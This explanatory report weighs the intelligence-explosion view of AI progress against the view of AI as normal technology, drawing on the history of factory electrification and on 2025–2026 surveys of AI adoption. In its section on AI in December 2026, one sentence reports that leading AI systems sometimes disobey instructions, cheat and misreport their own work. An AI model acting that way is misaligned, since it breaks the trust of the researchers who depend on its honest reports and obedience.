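# Intelligence explosion or ordinary technology: the evidence on how AI would move from human-level to superhuman

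## Two expectations about AI beyond human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches human level, in the usual sense, when it can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Researchers disagree about what would follow. Some expect AI at that level to take over the research that produces better AI, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. Others expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, whose effects reached people gradually as companies built products and organisations learned to use them. Governments and firms could watch gradual effects and respond to them, but they would have to do most of their preparation before a burst of progress.

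"Beyond human level" can refer to very different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that at least matches the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. The word "superhuman" means little unless the tasks are specified, since chess programs passed the best human players long ago without coming near AGI or ASI.

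### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on repetition. As the philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at other intellectual work.

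*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents the current form of the idea. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and people from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. AI systems that can do research and development (R&D) add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that add to it further. Better chips could contribute to the same loop, but manufacturing and construction take years, whereas a better algorithm can be used almost at once. The paper therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of computer chips stays fixed.

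Some economists use the term for something more extreme. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Mathematically, this happens under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the curve approaches a vertical line at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality; modellers generally expect their equations to stop matching the world before that date. From here on, this report uses Chan and colleagues' definition. The distinction matters because a proof that infinite growth is impossible would not rule out a tenfold speed-up.

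"Recursive self-improvement" has caused at least as much confusion. Researchers at METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth or to run without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses it strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company adds, "We are not there yet". Ord uses it much more broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Below, the phrase has this broad sense: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still, and progress may or may not speed up. This keeps the definition from settling questions that need evidence.

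Cunningham and colleagues call the stronger condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even without more human researchers or computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires it, but automating all of AI research might not be enough to produce it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated workforce.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends the expectation from AI to technology in general. It argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This would require more than rapid progress in AI, because a new drug or material has to pass through laboratories, factories and regulators, and faster researchers do not automatically speed up any of these.

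### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University named the rival view in April 2025 in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They mean the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They describe AI as a tool, rejecting the picture of it as a separate, highly autonomous species, and predict that its transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

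The word "normal" has misled many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor apply it even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. These are general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Normal technologies can also be disruptive. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that their history has usually included financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulation caught up.

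The prediction of slow effects rests on a distinction that economists and historians of technology have long drawn between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention yields a new method or capability, innovation here means turning it into a product people can use, and diffusion is the product's spread into everyday life. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into the time individuals need to learn a tool and the time organisations and laws need to adapt to it. Narayanan gives an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the invention; a code editor built on them is the product; individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters; and adaptation would come with extreme personalisation.

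Each stage has its own pace, so rapid invention and slow diffusion can go together. For example, when OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, it could offer them to a vast number of ChatGPT users immediately. Almost a year later, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then built an automatic switch into its next release, GPT-5, so that users no longer had to choose a model, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The case is also slight evidence against the slow view, since one product change quickly removed the barrier, though this barrier was easier to remove than one that requires retraining a workforce or amending a law.

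Whether AI models disappoint or impress is therefore not evidence for or against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, since they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Much of the public argument confuses how fast AI capability grows with how fast society adopts it.

### Where the views conflict

Up to this point a person could hold both views, expecting AI to advance quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and law firms change at their usual speed. The views conflict over AI research itself. Chan and colleagues think automation may well arrive there before it reaches most other work, because the work is largely digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone. These companies also avoid much of what slows diffusion elsewhere, because they are their own customers and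 can use a new system to develop the next one without waiting for a buyer.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so improving a system's technical design cannot remove them. They also judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. That judgement now looks weaker, at least for partial recursive self-improvement, because by September 2026 Chan and colleagues had reported that research staff at leading AI companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. The bottlenecks are a stronger objection, and Chan and colleagues take them seriously. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation,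 and a large training run can last three months or more. The two camps disagree here largely about whether such limits would only dampen an acceleration or prevent it.

They also disagree about whether superhuman ability would bring superhuman power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that many real-world skills leave room for a machine to far outperform people. In chess, a vast amount of calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. But they argue that a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract nearly all the information available for forecasting an election, and that the remaining error is irreducible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never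 selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to suppose that they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had always counted the tools people have mastered, including AI, as part of human ability, which therefore rises as the tools improve.

They hold that even where AI does pull ahead, its power is limited mostly from outside, by the institutions that decide what a system may do. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to intervene. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They write that generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But they fear that checks between states, companies and branches of government hold only while no actor can vastly out-think the others. They also give an example in which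 slow diffusion makes matters worse. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. The argument from slow adoption is weakest in cases like this, where a single user can do great harm and only the defence depends on wide adoption.

### What counts as rapid or gradual

Writers often use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The start and end points usually remain vague, which makes these labels unclear. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, set the start at AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs,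 weighted by economic value, and the end at AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of that work, gives the time between these points as about three years and compares the path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Progress in AI capability alone can be measured in years of progress per calendar year. Chan and colleagues consider a pace ten times today's, at which a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, provides an example. Genewein and colleagues take it to improve about threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates they cite. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 3^10, or roughly 59,000. At ten times the pace, the same gain would take one year.

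In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19 percent a year. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases fell between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, the earlier of them around the beginning of agriculture, and the records for those millennia are sparse. A takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would thus have no precedent in recorded economic history.

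A takeoff can pass this test and still surprise nearly everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output constant at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
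| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this counts as slow under Christiano's test. Yet the statistics for year 1 look ordinary, and three years later the economy is about to double in twelve months. Thompson observed that in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Those figures are equally consistent with the normal-technology view and with the top rows of the table.

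Another limitation of Christiano's test is that it measures AI's ability and its adoption together. If an AI company went through a software intelligence explosion while the rest of the economy stayed the same, world output would barely change at first. Counting years of progress per calendar year would detect the explosion, but not whether it had affected anyone outside the company.

### AI in December 2026

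AI now far exceeds most people at some intellectual tasks and remains unreliable at others. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, misreport their own work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, so recursive self-improvement in the wide sense is already under way. Self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September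 2026 that the feedback was still too weak for it, though apparently getting stronger.

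## How long electricity took to change factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow effects draws on a historical comparison. The slides titled *AI as Normal Technology* use the electrification of factories as the example of a technology that required new organisations and business models. The economic historian Paul David had compared computers with electricity in a short 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", when companies had been buying computers for years with little visible gain in productivity. David thought the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, had once posed the same puzzle. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900, as History News Network retells the argument, would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In an earlier version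 of the paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, David urged economists to take a long view of such transitions and to remember that their course depends on accidents and earlier choices.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs what happened inside American factories from the writings of engineers and managers of the time. Before electricity, a factory typically had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole system ran all day, however few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the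 whole factory could stop.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts, and the factory floor looked much as before. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way, using power from a dam upriver. Small workshops also had reason to switch, because small steam engines wasted fuel. They burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large engine could run on 1.5, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Printers and clothing makers liked the cleanliness and steady speed of motors.

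During the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which they divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors across perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now stop one group while the others ran, and the shops no longer had to line up with a central shaft. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a 25 percent saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

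The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel anywhere in the building, lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and operators could control the speed of each machine more exactly. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power. These figures come from enthusiasts at engineering meetings. Devine judges that they were well ahead of normal practice, so the figures probably describe good cases rather than average ones.

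Unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected statistics on the methods factories used, so Devine infers the date from textbooks, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes. One shoe factory in Maine turned its old line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

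The table gives Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The shares refer to the total power capacity for driving machinery; water wheels and other engines supplied the rest. Both productivity measures start from 100 in 1879.

| Year | Steam engines | Electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
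| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Electric motors supplied more than half of the power used in factories by 1919, 36 years after their first use in a factory. Over the previous three decades, output per hour had grown by about 1.3 percent a year. In the next ten years it grew by 72 percent, or 5.6 percent a year, and output per unit of capital rose after falling for four decades.

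In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) examined whether electricity caused the surge. They found that growth in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined, accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so a common cause is more likely than a series of separate inventions. The industries that electrified more also tended to increase their output per unit of capital more, a relationship that strengthened during the 1920s and is better evidence for electricity's role than the timing alone.

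The labour market also changed. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright attribute the unusually fast growth of the 1920s to the combination of electrification and these labour-market changes, each of which made the other more productive. A country that electrified without such changes might have seen a smaller surge in growth.

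Homes got electricity on a different timetable from factories. According to Ingram, 8 percent of American homes had it in 1907. Official US statistics show about a third with electricity in 1920 and two-thirds in 1930. Only about one farm in ten had it in 1930, since a power line to a few scattered customers rarely paid for itself. Most farms got electricity after the federal government began to finance rural lines in the mid-1930s, and by 1950 more than three-quarters had it.

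### Why factories changed so slowly

According to David and Wright, electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing serviceable plants built for steam or water power brought a poor return. Devine's figures show that between 1899 and 1909, as the electric share rose from 5 to 25 percent, factories added 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors but still added 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly. Unit drive also cost more in motor capacity. A group of machines sharing one motor rarely needs full power all at once, whereas separate motors must each meet the peak demand of one machine, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times as large. The best time to buy them was when putting up a new building, and many firms did so in the investment boom of the 1920s.

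Factories also needed cheap power from outside. In the early 1890s a large plant could still drive its machinery more cheaply with steam, and in 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Steam turbines could make power far more cheaply, but only in large stations with many customers. Samuel Insull, who ran the Commonwealth Edison Company, found those customers by merging small utilities and their markets into one system. State regulation also allowed utilities to largely escape control by individual towns and build regional networks. The real price of power fell substantially after 1914–1917, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57 percent of factory motor capacity.

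Cheap power was of limited use while toolmakers still designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors. That year one engineer called for a complete redesign of machine tools, but a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap, simple and suited to the new power networks, but operators could not easily vary their speed. This mattered less as manufacturers turned to specialised machines that did one job at a nearly constant speed.

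Firms then had to learn how to use what they had bought. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free, because installing unit drive did not automatically raise a firm's output. The new factories also favoured reliable workers who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another, and American high schools were producing more of them by the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that Britain gained less from electricity partly because its old apprenticeships were declining and no comparable system of technical schooling had replaced them.

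The length of the lag therefore depends on when one starts counting. Nearly forty years passed between the first factory motor and the productivity surge, but for most of that time a typical manufacturer could not buy cheap power or machines designed to have their own motors. The lag was less than ten years if counted from the fall in power prices during the First World War. How the history applies to AI depends on whether today's systems are more like the motors of 1883, which lacked nearly all the supporting technology they needed, or those of 1917.

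### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory takes time and money, but economic statistics record little of this effort as investment. They count a new motor as capital but mostly leave out the months engineers spend working out where machines should stand and workers spend learning new routines. From this gap, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and then climbs. While firms are building up the unrecorded assets, productivity looks worse than it is. Later, when those assets raise output without appearing as inputs, productivity growth looks better than it is.

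Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years the owner takes ten workers off production to plan and build a new layout. In the third year the ten return to production, and all 100 workers make 115 units.

| Year | Goods | Redesign work, valued at cost | Goods plus redesign | Goods per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
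| 3 | 115 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

Statistics that count only the goods show productivity falling by 10 percent and then jumping by 28 percent. Counting the redesign as output removes the fall and reduces the jump to 15 percent. Even the 15 percent figure overstates the gain, because the owner invested 20 units' worth of work in the new layout. If that investment would have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, 2 of the 15 extra units are an ordinary return and 13 are a true gain in productivity.

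Electrification fits this pattern only in part. Output per hour grew slowly at first but did not fall over any decade in Devine's figures. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919. David and Wright note that factories often added motors to their existing equipment, which would lower this ratio. But the ratio had already fallen by more than a fifth by 1889, when motors supplied less than 1 percent of factory power, so something other than electricity must have caused the early decline.

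The J-curve is also easy to misuse in arguments about the present, because productivity would be flat both if firms were building hidden assets and if a new technology did little for them. Economists need separate evidence of the hidden investment to tell these cases apart. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson look for it in share prices, because a company's market value should exceed the value of its recorded assets if investors believe it also owns valuable unrecorded ones.

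### Electrification as evidence about AI

David turned to electricity in 1990 because its delay resembled the one that puzzled economists at the time. A case chosen for its delay can show that long delays happen, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. There are also few other cases to compare it with. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, cite the economic historian Alexander Field's survey of eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all eleven. Steam spread far more slowly than electricity. In 1870, more than 150 years after Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture still accounted for two-thirds of British steam power. Steam also brought no sudden acceleration in productivity like that of the 1920s.

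Other innovations spread much faster. Ford's moving assembly line matured just before the First World War and was widely used by the end of the 1920s, partly because Ford published the engineering details. The 1930 US census found radios in about 40 percent of homes, ten years after commercial broadcasting began. Both have narrower uses than electricity, but they show that the speed of adoption depends heavily on what users must rebuild. According to Devine, manufacturers who replaced water power with steam before 1870 did not have to reorganise their factories in anything like the way electricity later required.

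Later research has also weakened the case based on electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that the strong American link between electrification and lasting productivity gains did not hold generally in the other countries. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, they found a moderate link at best. David and Wright had seen much more similarity between Britain and the United States. Manufacturing productivity accelerated after the war in Britain too, and output per unit of capital rose in every industry group.

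The two studies also disagree about whether latecomers catch up quickly. David and Wright wrote that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as widely in British manufacturing as in American. Ristuccia and Solomou found that the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as America had in 1920. Both can be right, because a factory may have a motor on every machine and still use little power. Price probably explains some of the difference, since British manufacturers in 1935 paid about 50 percent more for electricity than American ones. For AI, the disagreement is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of a late boom as much as forecasts of a quick one. It doesn't affect Devine's account of why redesigning factories takes time.

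David and Wright themselves warned against predicting the future from a resemblance between two curves. They calculated that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy roughly as far as electricity had spread through its factories at the start of the century. They thought this was a good reason not to be disappointed with computers yet, but it didn't mean a surge had to follow, because the path would depend on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made. The blogger oliviahelens makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that gradual effects don't imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

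Critics of the comparison also argue that AI needs much less rebuilding. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people can fit AI into their work almost trivially, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, and often do so without waiting for their employer. On this view, the pace of adoption depends more on the most eager users than on cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. Unit drive, by contrast, generally required a new building. But electric motors were also easy to adopt when they merely replaced steam engines, and most factories gained little from them at that stage. Easy first use is therefore better evidence of how soon people will try AI than of how soon an organisation will change its work enough to benefit greatly. Unlike a motor, though, AI could shorten that second period as well, if it can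 plan the reorganisation and write the software for it.

The most important difference between electricity and AI is that AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. Defenders of the comparison can reply that every general-purpose technology has helped improve itself to some degree. Devine's history supports them. General Electric used electric drive in the factories where it made electrical equipment. Larger turbines also made power cheaper, which attracted customers, and the larger market paid for still larger turbines. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project. They note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and expect automation to keep increasing gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but thinks gradual growth can still become extremely fast.

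The reply shows that such feedback is old, but not that it was ever as strong as it might be in AI. Devine reports that the efficiency of generating electricity rose a little more than fourfold between 1905 and 1955, or about 3 percent a year. Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of AI triples every year. The comparison is rough, because physics limits the efficiency of a power station and people still do much of the research on AI. The feedback in electricity was also slow because each round required a company to build a power station and find customers for the output, whereas a better algorithm needs neither. But the history of factory power cannot show whether AI's feedback would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

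## How quickly AI is being adopted, compared with electricity

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put AI use anywhere from under 10 percent to almost 90 percent, mainly because researchers asked different people about different kinds of use. The surveys all show that use is growing and that far fewer people use AI heavily than use it at all.

### Who uses AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau runs the broadest of these surveys. Every two weeks it contacts 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the last two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Between 17 and 20 percent said yes from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), and the figure had reached 25.0 percent by early December 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches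 the layoff math*). Three-quarters of businesses still did not report using AI, even though a shop owner who asks a chatbot to draft one advertisement counts as a user.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the original question in September 2025, and about 30 percent said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. The question then stayed the same, so wording doesn't explain the later rise to 40.7 percent in October 2026. Following an executive order, the questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, which could affect the figures again.

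Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. In early 2025, around 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use in June matched those plans. By December 2026, use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2 percent expected to be using AI six months later.

Counting every firm equally understates how many people work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

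The polling company Gallup found that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. A year earlier the figures were 45, 23 and 10 percent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily users grew from 22 to 30 percent of all users, so AI use became more frequent as well as more widespread. In February 2026 half of employees used AI, but only 41 percent said that their organisation had adopted it to improve how it worked (Kemp 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Some employees seem to start using AI before their employers adopt it.

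Surveys of executives and managers give the highest adoption figures. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. About a third worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the result is weak evidence about a typical business. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

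| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026, from Lichtenberg | US businesses of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | At work, daily | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
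| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Staff at all levels, many at large companies | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

### Effects on profits, productivity and jobs

In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That share had not changed in a year, although the share of organisations extending AI across the whole enterprise had risen from 38 to 44 percent. About 6 percent said that AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5 percent of profit. These organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones, much as the factories that gained most from electricity did so after rearranging their machines. But the survey cannot establish that redesign caused the profits, since successful companies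 can also better afford to redesign.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the whole group expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. By contrast, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 5.6 percent *a year* in the 1920s. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that, according to the bank Goldman Sachs, only 10 percent of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had quantified AI's effect in particular uses. Only 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings.

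In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. These findings fit the early part of a productivity J-curve, but they also fit a technology that does little for most firms. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports benefits mainly in individual tasks, not in wider workplace systems.

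The effect on jobs also looks small. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and departing workers whom companies didn't replace. It may also include layoffs with other causes, because a company in financial trouble may prefer to blame AI.

Sales of AI have grown much faster than its measured benefits. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. In first-quarter results for 2026, Google's cloud business had grown by 63 percent and Amazon's by 28 percent, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). Cloud companies sell much besides AI, so these figures are only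 a rough guide to demand for it. Revenue may also reflect customers' hopes or their fear of falling behind as much as proven savings.

### AI beside earlier technologies

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. They add that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

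It is fairer to measure adoption from the release of each technology's first mass-market product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey that found 40 percent of US adults had adopted generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent for personal computers within three. They object to this comparison because a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot and its owners may have used it for many more hours. The table compares these figures with those for electricity and radio.

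| Technology | Starting point | Share reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | First factory motor, 1883 | 25% of factory power | 26 |
| Electricity in US homes | First sales of power, 1882 | About a third of homes | 38 |
| Radio in US homes | Commercial broadcasting, about 1920 | About 40% of homes | 10 |
| Personal computers | First mass-market product | 20% of adults | 3 |
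| Generative AI | First mass-market product | 40% of adults | 2 |
| AI in US businesses | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 25% of businesses | 4 |

The two 25 percent figures, which make AI adoption look more than six times as fast as factory electrification, measure different things. Electric motors made up a quarter of all the capacity for driving machinery in 1909, whereas the quarter of businesses using AI in 2026 includes some that use it for a few minutes a week. Counting business adoption from ChatGPT's release also makes AI look faster, because many companies used older kinds of machine learning long before then.

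The share of working hours in which people use AI is more comparable to the factory measure. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent for generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors supplied under 1 percent of factory power six years after their first use and 5 percent after sixteen. By this rough measure, AI had spread about as far by 2024 as electric motors had by the 1890s, in a fraction of the time. The productivity surge came about three decades after the early 1890s. AI use has grown since 2024, but even this comparison probably overstates its progress, because AI does only part of the work in an hour when someone consults it.

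### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion

Fast early adoption is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because most of the barriers they describe come after first use. They first discuss decisions in which mistakes can badly hurt people. They reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old methods. More complex models are harder to check. A tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on the doctor having spotted the problem.

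Regulators often enforce this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. Public institutions may be unable to change even when the harm from delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

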